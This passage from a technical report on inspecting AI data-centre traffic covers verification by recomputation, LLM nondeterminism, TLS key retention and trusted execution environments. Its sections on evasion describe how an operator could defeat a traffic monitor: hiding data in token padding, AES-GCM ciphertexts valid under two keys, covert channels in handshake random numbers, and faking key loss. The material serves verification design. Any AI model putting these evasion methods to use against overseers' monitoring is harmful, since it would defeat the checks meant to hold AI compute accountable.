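About $2^{128}$ wrong keys would encrypt the first 16-byte block of the recomputed answer to match the recording. About one would match over two blocks, and practically none over three. So if the answer is at least 48 bytes long and correct, almost certainly exactly one key encrypts it to the recording, and if it is wrong, almost certainly no key does.

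The recording therefore contains the evidence, but finding it means searching up to $2^{256}$ keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years to try them all. Knowing the plaintext doesn't usefully shorten the search, because cryptographers designed AES to withstand attackers who have both a message and its ciphertext. If the verifier had a shortcut, an eavesdropper could use it too, to confirm guesses about other people's messages.

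Checking more records doesn't help either. If each check of a false record exposes it with probability $q$, the chance of catching an operator who falsifies a fraction $p$ of the records is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

$q$ is close to 1 when the traffic is readable and can be recomputed exactly, so 3,000 checks are usually enough to catch an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. If the key is gone and the false records have the right length, $q$ is 0 and no number of checks will catch the operator.

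### Running the session again

The tenant could offer to repeat the session on the same machine, with the same software and the same question. But the repeat would use different keys, because the driver and the GPU make new ones for every session.

Suppose the repeated computation is identical to the last bit and the answer again begins with A. If the new keystream starts with 5E, the first byte of ciphertext is 1F instead of the earlier DD. Honest and dishonest tenants would both get a mismatch like this, so it is not evidence for or against the declaration.

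Repeating the old handshake exactly would require the deleted private values. Anyone who still had one of them could decrypt the recording without repeating the session.

### Why plaintext may not match either

Recomputing AI workloads has a second weakness, unrelated to encryption. The same model often gives slightly different numbers for the same question, and sometimes a different answer, so an exact comparison can fail even when the record is accurate and fully readable. Engineers have made a lot of progress in reducing this variation since 2025, but that doesn't help recover a lost key.

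The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits, so the order of additions matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit numbers:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

The second sum loses the 1 because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Different chips also round differently inside the circuits that multiply matrices. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs, an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

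A server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds up partial results, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the serving software's scheduler and cache determine the inputs to each calculation, so fixing the arithmetic alone does not make answers repeatable.

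A tiny numerical difference can change the output when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the two best candidates was below 0.1 nats, a unit of log-probability, at about 1% of positions. Moving to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063 nats, enough to reverse some of those choices. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer usually differs too. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere.

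Without countermeasures, models gave a different answer on at least one of three GPU types for 31% to 100% of the test problems, depending on the model and the test. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one question in 1,000 runs, although it was set to always choose the most likely token.

Some mismatches have more ordinary causes. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard template inserts today's date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed solely because the date had changed. A verifier who repeats a workload months later would also have the wrong date in the prompt unless the operator had recorded the full prompt.

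For traffic that the operator has stored, variation affects only the comparison between the recorded and recomputed answers. Variation is a bigger problem for traffic inside the cluster that the operator has to regenerate, because the regenerated data must also match the hash. Cankaya suggests that an operator who logged details such as the batch size at the time might be able to reproduce the data exactly, but calls this speculative.

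### Reproducing every bit

One response is to remove the variation in output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that calculating with 32-bit numbers largely does this. Results still differ slightly between GPUs, but usually by too little to change a token.

Cooper and colleagues went further by also fixing the order of additions in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Those layers then gave results that were identical to the last bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The full answers also matched on all three in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the answer to one problem differed because of one token, which they traced to a part of the software they had left unchanged.

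These tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one GPU at a time. The method also avoids tensor cores, the circuits that make GPUs fast at multiplying matrices. For some calculations, tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as the GPU's general-purpose circuits, so a large AI company would be reluctant to give them up.

Badash and colleagues developed a method that lets the operator keep its normal software. They worked out how the tensor cores of three GPU generations round and add, then imitated them on an ordinary CPU. In all of their tests, the CPU reproduced large matrix multiplications bit for bit. The verifier has to know which GPU did the original work. Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about tenfold, which might be acceptable for a small sample of records.

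Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, studied models that store their weights as 8-bit integers. Integer sums come out the same in any order, so variation enters only when the software multiplies the sums by scaling factors and rounds. Chen removed this variation by restricting the factors to powers of two. Two competing programs then produced identical text for all eight test prompts, compared with none before the change, on models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models' ability to predict text changed by less than half a percent.

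*Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is already deterministic from end to end. The paper also reports that an earlier method of fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method with less overhead for inference, in which the server generates text at full speed, checks it against a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that doesn't match. The server does this extra work only for customers who ask for reproducible answers.

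Exact recomputation looks achievable if the operator prepares for it. The operator has to record the software version, the GPU type and the full input, and in some designs also run the original workload on special software. An operator who did none of this can't make exact recomputation possible afterwards.

### Allowing small differences

The other response is to accept answers that are close enough. Karvonen and colleagues use the fact that a language model's choice of words is random only in a controlled way. For each candidate token $i$, the software takes the model's score $\ell_i$, adds a random number $g_i$ multiplied by a setting called the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. A short number called the seed determines all the random numbers. A verifier with the seed can therefore repeat the choice and measure how far the recorded token $t$ is from the expected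 one:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

If the verifier chooses the same token as the one recorded, $\delta$ is zero. A small value suggests that rounding decided a near-tie, while a large one suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens. It can process the question and the recorded answer in a single pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again.

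More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in tests. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. It had more trouble detecting subtle changes, such as a slight increase in one model's sampling temperature when honest providers might be using either of two GPU types.

Chen's experiments suggest that tolerances in general can expose a substituted workload but leave a cheater some room for small changes. Chen introduced five kinds of rounding error into a model's calculations and ran a set of standard checks on the results. Four of the five went undetected in every test. Each error moved a result by at most one step of the number format, and correct software can differ by that much too. Feeding in the wrong data, however, could move results by tens of thousands of steps.

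None of these methods works on ciphertext. Karvonen and colleagues' check starts by giving the model the question and the recorded answer, so the verifier must be able to read both. Allowing small differences between $P$ and $C$ wouldn't help, because the distance between them depends on the keystream. A correct answer, a nearly correct one and a completely wrong one would each differ from a long ciphertext in about half of their bits. With the right key and nonce, a nearly correct answer would encrypt to a nearly correct ciphertext, so the verifier could again allow small differences.

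### What ciphertext still shows

Encryption hides what a message contains but not that it was sent. Network equipment needs a readable address to deliver a packet, so a tap can record which two devices communicated, in which direction and when. If the encryption runs between two gateways, the tap may record only the gateways' addresses. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, plus an authentication tag that is usually 16 bytes, so a tap also reveals the exact length of each message unless the sender adds padding.

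Such a record can contradict a declaration, for example by showing that a server declared idle exchanged terabytes of data. Cankaya notes that large training runs split across groups of machines are directly measurable, because the groups have to exchange gradients over the compute fabric. Encrypting the gradients doesn't hide the regular bursts of heavy traffic, which would be hard to explain on a cluster declared to be only answering customers' questions.

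The absence of bursts is weaker evidence, because more than 9,000 of Google's TPUs can belong to one group, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside it without sending traffic past a tap between groups. Bursts also don't identify the model or the data. Even when traffic between accelerators is readable, confirming that a cluster ran only the declared workload is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

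Message lengths allow a more specific check. In the streaming format that Cankaya uses as an example, "Hello" travels in a message of 228 characters, so "Hi" would take 225. If the service encrypts each token's message separately and adds no padding, the verifier can recompute an answer and compare its token lengths with the recorded message lengths. A long series of matches is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it would be easy to fake, because someone hiding other data could cut it into pieces of the right lengths.

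The link between the CPU and GPU exposes more. Gu and colleagues examined the memory that an H100's driver shares with the host and found several kinds of unencrypted information:

| What the host can observe | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Sequence numbers and queue positions | How many commands the driver sent, and when |
| Number of queue slots that a command fills | Often the type of command |
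| Duration of a memory transfer | Whether it was small (up to 256 bytes) or large (4,096 bytes) |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory, signed but not encrypted | When the driver freed memory |
| A counter for memory faults | When a program accessed memory incorrectly |

The host can find the command queues by scanning memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. In 4,394 transfers timed over the life of one virtual machine, the large transfers took distinctly longer, but the small ones, from 8 to 256 bytes, were hard to tell apart.

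This information could show that a GPU was busy when the operator had declared it idle. But it is in the server's memory, where a network tap can't record it, so the verifier would depend on logs from the operator's own software. Gu and colleagues also found that the host can change the queue positions. The logs would therefore be another unverified claim by the operator unless the verifier had its own trusted way to record the information.

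### A check on traffic volume

The simplest use of this information is to compare the amount of traffic with the declared workload. Cankaya's estimate for a unit of 256 GPUs provides the numbers. The unit has 32 servers, 26 of which generate answers at the rate that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published for its own servers, about 14,800 tokens per second each. That makes about 385,000 tokens per second, and each one travels in a message of about 250 bytes:

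$$385{,}000 \times 250 \times 8\ \text{bits} \approx 0.77\ \text{Gb/s}$$

If the operator declares one hour at this rate, or 1.39 billion tokens, the messages should total 347 gigabytes. If each message has its own 16-byte tag, the ciphertext should total 369 gigabytes, not counting packet headers. A tap reading of 370 gigabytes would support the declaration, while a reading of 100 or 1,000 gigabytes would give the verifier good reason to question it.

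The prediction depends heavily on how the service packages its tokens:

| Packaging | Expected traffic |
|---|---|
| 250 bytes per token | 0.77 Gb/s |
| 250 bytes plus a 16-byte tag | 0.82 Gb/s |
| 200 bytes per token | 0.62 Gb/s |
| Two tokens in each 254-byte message | 0.39 Gb/s |

The 200-byte figure is close to the overhead that Cankaya and colleagues assume in their paper on the Secure Gateway Device. They also note that a message sometimes contains several tokens.

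Estimates for larger clusters vary just as much. Scaling up the 256-GPU unit gives about 300 Gb/s for 100,000 GPUs. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* estimates 400 Gb/s for a cluster of that size, and the token rate in another calculation by Cankaya implies 200 Gb/s. A verifier would need the service's message format and token counts, because a general estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

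Cankaya also describes 0.77 Gb/s as a minimum for a unit that does nothing but inference at full capacity. Other traffic, such as backups or transfers between data centres, could be larger, so traffic above the estimate doesn't prove a violation.

If the volumes match, the verifier learns that the link carried about as much data as the declared service would have produced. The measured volume is also a firm upper limit on how much data left through that link. In the example, at most 370 gigabytes can have left in that hour, whatever they contained.

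The match doesn't show that the data consisted of the declared answers, or even of text. An approved model and a banned one can produce the same number of tokens. Image generation produces about 300 times as much raw output per GPU-hour as a language model, according to Cankaya, but the packaging inflates text so much that the two kinds of service can send similar volumes.

The packaging also leaves room to hide data. Cankaya notes that a token needs only 2 to 4 bytes, so software at both ends could send the real answers in 4 bytes and fill the other 246 with something else. The verifier would notice this immediately on an unencrypted link, but on an encrypted one the traffic volume would still match. A single 256-GPU unit could send out about 95 megabytes of hidden data per second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three hours.

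A smaller leak wouldn't need to imitate the expected traffic volume. Cankaya calculates that leaking 0.1% of the answers from a 100,000-GPU cluster would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. If the cluster's total traffic is 200 Gb/s, a volume check that tolerates a 1% error would miss a leak more than 600 times that size.

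## Checking traffic when the operator has kept the keys

An operator can decrypt traffic later if its software held the session keys and saved them. Cankaya points out that outside a TEE, the server's host typically holds these keys and can share them after the session, so encryption alone doesn't rule out a check. In the inventory of links, this applies to the MACsec, IPsec and PSP sessions that the operator runs, and to TLS sessions that end in the operator's software.

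The operator has to start saving keys before the session begins, because TLS 1.3 has forward secrecy with or without a TEE.

### From a saved key to a recomputed answer

The check on an unencrypted link needs a few extra steps:

1. When the session starts, the operator's software saves the session key, together with a session identifier and whatever else decryption will require. It also sends the verifier a commitment to the key.
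2. The tap hashes the ciphertext, and the operator stores the ciphertext with any headers that decryption needs.
3. The operator keeps the key to itself until the session has expired.
4. The verifier challenges a hash. The operator feeds the matching ciphertext, the key and the declaration into the verification cluster.
5. The cluster hashes the ciphertext and compares the result with the tap's hash.
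6. The cluster checks that the key belongs to this session, decrypts the data and checks the tags.
7. The cluster runs the declared model on the decrypted question, compares the result with the decrypted answer, and erases the key.

Waiting until the session has expired protects the operator. AES-GCM uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who has the key to a live session can forge messages as well as read them. Once both ends have closed the session, neither will accept a forged message.

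A saved key is not enough by itself:

| What the operator saves | Why the cluster needs it |
|---|---|
| Session identifier | To find the right key for a stretch of traffic |
| Key, or the secret behind it | To decrypt |
| Name of the cipher | To know how to derive the keys and use them |
| Nonces, or a starting value and an unbroken count of messages | Each message has its own nonce |
| Unencrypted headers that the tag covers | The tag check fails without them, even on intact data |
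| The recorded handshake | To check that the key belongs to the session |

TLS 1.3 computes each nonce from the session's secret and a message count, so the operator can reconstruct the nonces if no messages are missing. IPsec and MACsec packets carry part of the nonce in a header. Discarding those headers could make the packets impossible to decrypt, even with the correct key.

Cankaya notes that operators rarely keep protocol headers for long, and nobody can reproduce a hash of the raw traffic without them. Either the tap can hash only the contents of each packet, or the parties can store the headers, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the verifier's storage. On an encrypted link, the hashed contents would have to include the cipher's own header.

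### TLS key logs

Software developers already save TLS keys when they debug a program. They usually save them in a text file, where each line contains a label for the type of secret, a 32-byte random number that the client sent at the start of the session, and the secret. The random number is sent unencrypted, so a debugging tool can use it to find the right line for a recorded session. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) documents the format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops TLS.

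The file doesn't include the cipher, so a tool may also need the recorded handshake. With TLS 1.2, anyone who has the logged "master" secret could resume the session or impersonate either end, so an operator should release the secret only after nobody can resume the session.

Thomson and colleagues intend key logs for test data only and write that the mechanism "MUST NOT be used in a production system." They recommend leaving the logging code out of released software so that nobody can switch it on. The format shows that decrypting traffic later is routine, but an AI service with paying customers is a production system, so its operator would need a better-protected way to collect and store the keys.

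### What companies built to monitor their own networks

Large companies want to read their own internal traffic to find intruders, diagnose faults and pass audits. With older versions of TLS, they could do this by giving a monitoring device a copy of the server's long-term key. TLS 1.3 removed the key exchanges that made this possible.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with security vendors and banks on replacements. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide in September 2025. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes three designs that the project built from commercial products:

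| Design | What the key store holds | Did the project demonstrate later decryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Exported session keys | Keys for every session | Yes |
| Bounded-lifetime Diffie-Hellman keys | One key pair per server and period | Yes |
| Middlebox that ends one TLS session and opens another | Keys for one or both sessions | No, only live decryption |

In the design with exported keys, a program on the server captures each session key as the server negotiates it. The program sends the key to a central store along with the client's random number, while a tap sends the encrypted packets to separate storage. To decrypt a session later, the analysis software uses the random number in the recorded handshake to look up the matching key. This works for any version of TLS and any cipher.

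In the bounded-lifetime design, the key store creates a Diffie-Hellman key pair before each period and installs it on the server. The server uses that pair for every session in the period instead of making a new one each time. To read a session later, the analysis software sends details of the handshake to the key store, which computes the session keys and returns them. The store doesn't send the software the private value, because it would unlock every session in the period.

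ETSI, a European standards body, had specified reused keys several years earlier. Its *Enterprise Transport Security* (2019) rejects exported session keys as impractical for a data centre because they might reach a monitoring device too late for live decryption, and because somebody has to match them with every stored session. The delay doesn't matter to a verifier who checks traffic weeks later. Matching keys to sessions takes work, but NIST's project did it using the client's random number. ETSI also has an IPsec version of its design, which would suit traffic between servers.

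ETSI's *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)* (2026) adapts the idea to ML-KEM, the key exchange meant to resist quantum computers. Normally the server picks a fresh random value $m$ for each session. In QSETS it computes $m$ from a long-lived secret seed, the two random numbers in the handshake and the client's public key $pk$:

$$m = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{seed},\ r_{\text{client}} \,\|\, r_{\text{server}},\ pk)$$

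In this simplified account, anyone with the seed and the recorded handshake can repeat the calculation and derive the session's keys. The handshake looks the same to ordinary clients, so an operator would only have to change its servers.

These precedents were easier than an inspection would be. NIST's laboratory copied traffic on a virtual switch and tested ordinary web, database and mail servers, and NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* restricts the techniques to traffic within an organisation. Everyone involved also wanted the decryption to succeed. An operator under inspection might prefer it to fail for certain sessions, and the program that captures the keys would run on the operator's own servers.

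### The objection about forward secrecy

Privacy advocates attacked ETSI's design as soon as it appeared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called it a weakened variant of TLS. The IETF objected to its original name, eTLS, because it implied the IETF's approval, and ETSI then renamed the design. PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy* reports that the EFF suggested "Extra Terrible Security" instead. The EFF argued that forward secrecy makes the whole internet safer and shouldn't be weakened to spare a few banks the cost of updating old monitoring systems.

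ETSI acknowledges in its 2026 specification that the design "intentionally sacrifices" forward secrecy, and that theft of the long-term secret exposes every session that relied on it.

The case of exported session keys is less clear, because the official documents disagree. NIST writes that this design maintains forward secrecy, while Thomson and colleagues write that forward secrecy doesn't hold once somebody has recorded the keys. They seem to be describing the theft of different keys. Stealing the server's long-term key still reveals no past session, as NIST claims, but stealing the key store reveals every session whose keys it holds. Thomson and colleagues' description is more useful for deciding whether to keep keys, since an attacker would go after the store.

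Middleboxes concentrate the risk further. *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2019) quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that a device decrypting everyone's traffic gives an attacker a single target.

These objections are weaker in an inspection because the operator has to store the traffic anyway. Storing ciphertext, with the keys in a separate, well-guarded store, is safer than storing plaintext, which a thief could read without keys. But this argument applies only to operators who would otherwise store plaintext. If a service keeps no record of its customers' questions, starting to store them in any form reduces those customers' privacy.

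### One ciphertext and two keys

A valid tag and harmless-looking plaintext under the key the operator releases don't prove that the machine at the other end received the same plaintext. With AES-GCM, a sender can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts correctly under two different keys.

The weakness is in the tag. For a message with two blocks of ciphertext, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the tag is roughly

$$T = C_1 H^2 + C_2 H + S$$

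The key determines $H$, and the key and nonce together determine $S$. Real tags use 128-bit blocks and a special kind of arithmetic, but remainders after division by 23 are enough to show the problem. Suppose the sender picks two keys:

| | $H$ | $S$ | Tag if $C_1 = 10$ and $C_2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 3 | 5 | $90 + 60 + 5 = 155$, remainder 17 |
| Key B | 4 | 7 | $160 + 80 + 7 = 247$, remainder 17 |

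The sender chose $C_1$ freely and solved one equation for the $C_2$ that makes the tag the same under both keys. A receiver with either key accepts the message, but each key decrypts it to a different plaintext.

The sender has to do this in advance. If the sender encrypted the message normally, finding another key that passes the tag check afterwards would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. But the operator may control both ends of an internal link and could pose as a customer on an external one.

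The sender can choose what a block contains under one key, but the same block then looks like noise under the other. That noise can't be hidden in a language model's answer, because the cluster recomputes the whole answer. It is easier to hide in uploaded files, because the cluster has nothing to compare them with and many file formats allow bytes that ordinary software skips. An operator who can hide noise in a file could also hide a separately encrypted message there, so the trick helps a cheater less than it first seems to. It still undermines the record as evidence, because the same recording is consistent with two accounts of what the machine received.

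### Tying the key to the session

The simplest remedy is to log a commitment to the key. Before any data crosses the link, the operator sends the verifier a hash of the key and the session identifier. The hash doesn't reveal the key. When the operator releases the key, the cluster hashes it again and compares the result with the commitment. This prevents the operator from choosing between two keys after it learns which records the verifier wants. An operator who planned the deception from the start could still commit to the harmless key.

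A key-committing scheme prevents a ciphertext from decrypting to a second valid message under another key. One way to make AES-GCM key-committing is to start every message with 32 zero bytes and have the receiver reject any message that decrypts without them. Anyone making a ciphertext that works under two keys would then have to find two keys that produce the same 32 bytes of keystream, which would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. The zeros would add about 13% to a 250-byte message carrying one token. The sending and receiving software would both have to change, which is realistic on links where the operator runs both ends but hard to arrange when one end is a member of the public.

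The last remedy uses the handshake. Instead of the session key, the operator saves and releases the private value that its server used in the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The cluster checks this against the public value in the recording. With the same prime and base as in the earlier example, 23 and 5, suppose the recording contains a client's public value of 17 and a server's public value of 11. The operator releases the server's private value, 9, and the cluster calculates

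$$5^{9} \bmod 23 = 11 \qquad\qquad 17^{9} \bmod 23 = 7$$

The first result matches the server's public value in the recording, so the cluster accepts 9 as genuine. The second is the shared secret, from which the cluster derives the session keys.

A false private value fails the first calculation:

| Released private value | Public value it gives | Public value in the recording | Shared secret it would give | Verdict |
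|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 11 | 7 | Accept |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 4 | Reject |

If the operator had released only the shared secret, the cluster could not have used the two public values to distinguish 7 from 4. With the private value, it can distinguish them even if no commitment was made at the time, provided that the operator kept the handshake and the tap hashed it.

ML-KEM allows a similar check. The server releases its random value $m$, and the cluster uses it with the client's public key to repeat the server's half of the exchange. This produces the shared secret and the server's message, and the cluster compares that message with the recording. With QSETS, the cluster can do the same from the seed.

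Two colluding machines could defeat the handshake check by completing a normal handshake and then preparing ciphertexts that also decrypt under a key they agreed on elsewhere. The check also needs a public value from the recorded traffic. A resumed TLS session may skip the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and MACsec switches often distribute keys encrypted under another shared key. In such cases the recording would contain no public value, so the operator would need a logged commitment.

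For most links, combining a logged commitment with a handshake check seems the practical choice, because it works with unmodified AES-GCM. It establishes one official key per session, and the verifier can then require that everything decrypted under that key make sense. A key-committing scheme is worth the extra trouble where large uploads enter the cluster.

### The cost of storing keys

The following figures are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a cluster opens 10,000 sessions per second and the operator saves 100 bytes for each:

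$$10{,}000 \times 100 \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \approx 86\ \text{GB per day}$$

The session rate matches the 10,000 requests per second that Cankaya assumes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, although one TLS session can carry many requests. The 100 bytes are also realistic, since the client's random number takes 32 bytes, the cipher's identifier takes 2, and the secrets for the two directions of traffic take 32 each, for a total of 98. Any later keys in the session derive from these secrets, so the operator doesn't have to save each new key.

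ETSI lists a longer package that also includes the handshake secrets. With the longer secrets that TLS uses with 256-bit AES, the package takes 226 bytes per session, or about 195 GB per day.

At 300 Gb/s, the rate estimated earlier for a cluster of this size, a day's traffic takes up about 3.2 petabytes, 37,500 times as much space as the keys.

| Illustration | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
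| Keys, 100 bytes per session | 86 GB | 32 TB |
| Commitments to the keys, 32 bytes each | 28 GB | 10 TB |
| Traffic at 300 Gb/s | 3.2 PB | 1,180 PB |

Cankaya and colleagues reach a similar annual total for traffic, 1,260 petabytes, and put the cost of the hard drives at about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the price they use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, a year's keys would fit on two drives costing €1,000 in total. NIST warns that the volume of exported keys can be very large, which may be a problem for a company's monitoring software but isn't one for an operator who is already storing the traffic.

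Reused keys need even less space. If 1,000 servers each changed their Diffie-Hellman pair every hour, the operator would store 24,000 private values per day instead of keys for 864 million sessions. The storage saved is too small to justify the added risk, since one stolen value would expose an hour of a server's traffic. But reuse helps a verifier, because the operator can't lose the key to one session it wants to hide without also losing the key to the rest of that server's traffic for the hour.

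### A target, a covert channel and a legal problem

A thief could carry a year's keys in a coat pocket. The keys would be useless without the ciphertext, but an intelligence agency that records internet traffic might have collected its own copy. NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management* recommends encrypting stored keys and giving each process access only to the keys it needs. NIST's builds kept the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. NIST also insists that nobody outside the data centre get access to stored session keys. That rule prohibits handing keys to a foreign inspector but allows a verification cluster inside the operator's facility.

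Cankaya and colleagues note that an operator who freely chooses its encryption keys could also use them as a covert channel. For example, an operator could hide data in the random numbers of a TLS handshake, which anyone on the route can read. A TLS server sends 32 such bytes per session. At 10,000 sessions per second, that is 2.56 Mb/s, about the rate Cankaya and colleagues estimate for leaking 0.1% of the answers from a 100,000-GPU cluster. QSETS already uses eight of those bytes to carry an identifier for the seed, and ordinary clients accept this.

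Making the keys predictable would close the channel but could let an attacker guess them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, as the Secure Gateway Device does for free header fields. In that procedure both parties reveal their numbers, so the verifier's equipment would also learn the session keys. The operator would want firm assurance that this equipment can't access the live traffic.

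Privacy law may require the operator to delete data that the verifier needs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long a company may hold personal data and gives people a right to have it erased, with an exception where the law obliges the company to keep it. An international agreement would probably need domestic legislation to create that obligation. Many AI providers also promise customers more privacy than the law requires. Cankaya observes that most privacy-focused services protect customers by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately, and saving keys would break that promise.

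Deleting a key is a convenient way to delete a session. The ciphertext still matches its hash, so the record of what crossed the link stays complete, but nobody can read it. A regulator may not accept this as erasure. The verifier and operator could also agree to keep keys for only a short time. Random sampling doesn't require years of readable traffic, so the verifier could check each month's records in the following month and then let the operator delete the keys.

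### Lost keys and withheld keys

Servers crash, and the program that captures keys will sometimes miss one. An operator with something to hide could also delete a key and blame a crash. The two cases look the same to an inspector, because the ciphertext and its hash are intact in both.

Timing helps to separate accidental key loss from concealment. The verifier can require the operator to report missing keys every day, before the verifier announces which records it will challenge, so that the operator can't wait to see whether a suspicious session is in the sample. If a key disappears only after a challenge, the operator deserves much less benefit of the doubt. The verification cluster can test the report by comparing the session identifiers in the stored handshakes with the logged commitments. The report should also include deletions made under privacy law.

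The verifier also needs an agreed limit on how many keys may go missing. Cankaya and colleagues propose something similar for hardware failures, which an operator can fake to send signals. They would screen the hashed data for suspicious failure rates. Suppose an honest operator loses one key in 10,000, and a dishonest one has no key for one session in 1,000:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of accusing the honest operator | Chance of catching the dishonest one |
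|---|---|---|
| 3 or more missing keys in 3,000 checks | 0.4% | 58% |
| 5 or more missing keys in 10,000 checks | 0.4% | 97% |

If the verifier excuses a few lost keys, the chance of detection at 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 58%, and the verifier needs more than three times as many checks to make up for it.

Allowing an operator to lose one session in 10,000 could hide about 324 GB per day at 300 Gb/s, if the lost sessions are of average size. That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in just over three days. An operator could hide more by "losing" its largest sessions, so the limit should apply to bytes as well as sessions.

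A strict limit is fair because storing a second copy of the keys takes only another 86 GB per day. If two separate stores each lose one key in 10,000 and the losses are independent, both copies are missing for one session in 100 million, or about 32 MB of traffic per day. A second copy wouldn't help if the capture program missed the key. To prevent that, the server could wait to send any data until both stores confirm that they have the key, although an outage in either store would then interrupt the service.

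## Making sessions in trusted execution environments checkable

Once a protected session that followed its protocol has ended, nobody can recover its keys, so the operator, tenant and verifier have to agree beforehand on how to check its traffic. They can leave the tapped link unencrypted, tap where the data is plaintext, or use an active tap as one endpoint of the encrypted session. They can also have software inside the trusted execution environment release keys or commitments, or run the compliance check there.

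| Choice | Whom the parties must trust | Privacy cost | Hardware change | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted link | The tenant must trust the operator | Operator can read the traffic | None, if a tap can reach the link | Challenged data is unreadable or doesn't match the recomputation |
| Tap on plaintext | At the gateway, the operator; inside the server, a new device | Operator or device can read the traffic | None at the gateway; new components inside the server | Missing hashes, or signs of tampering |
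| Active tap as an endpoint | The tap, which holds live keys | Tap can read and change everything | A new device on each link | An outage, or a session that bypasses the tap |
| Keys released from the TEE | The verification cluster | Cluster can read the sampled sessions | None on the H100 | Missing keys, or keys that fail to decrypt the recording |
| Plaintext commitments released from the TEE | The cluster, the manufacturer and the recording software | Cluster can read the sampled sessions | None | False commitments may go unnoticed |
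| Check inside the TEE | The manufacturer and the checking software | Only verdicts and logs leave the TEE | None for one virtual machine; new firmware or chips for a whole cluster | Possibly not at all |

### Leaving the link unencrypted

The operator can switch off confidential mode, which on an H100 takes effect at the GPU's next reset. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this for encrypted traffic between accelerators, or disclosing a limited set of keys if the hardware allows it. A tenant can also keep using the TEE and leave only the tapped link in plaintext, as Hopper's eight-GPU mode already does with NVLink.

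The tenant gives up some of its protection against the operator. Cankaya argues that customers would lose little privacy, because most privacy-focused AI providers already depend on rules such as keeping no logs. Taps on every exit could also expose an operator who smuggles customer data out of the building, a threat that TEEs also address. But taps protect customers less than a TEE does, because an employee could read a customer's questions inside the building without sending anything past a tap, and a verifier who checks a small random sample would probably miss one stolen conversation.

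Leaving traffic on copper links unencrypted helps only if a tap can reach it. Cankaya expects a modified switch or signal repeater to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Current repeaters each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, which Cankaya considers significant, but encrypting NVLink delays short messages far more.

An operator could promise to send plaintext but send ciphertext. A tap that only computes hashes wouldn't detect this, so the verifier would find out when it challenged the data and the verification cluster couldn't read it.

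### Tapping where the data is already plaintext

For an ordinary AI service, this choice requires no change to the encryption, because TLS usually ends before the traffic reaches the tap.

In a session that ends inside a TEE, the plaintext exists only in the virtual machine and the GPU, so the tap would have to be inside the server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG that could serve as this tap. It adds a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. This small chip, which has an open design, monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. A sealed enclosure around it reveals tampering.

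In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, possibly as part of a modified network card. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internals. If the card also handled encryption, the processor could hash the plaintext before the card encrypted it.

Current confidential modes prevent this arrangement because the tenant's virtual machine encrypts data before the network card receives it. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to let other companies' devices read GPU memory in confidential mode anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

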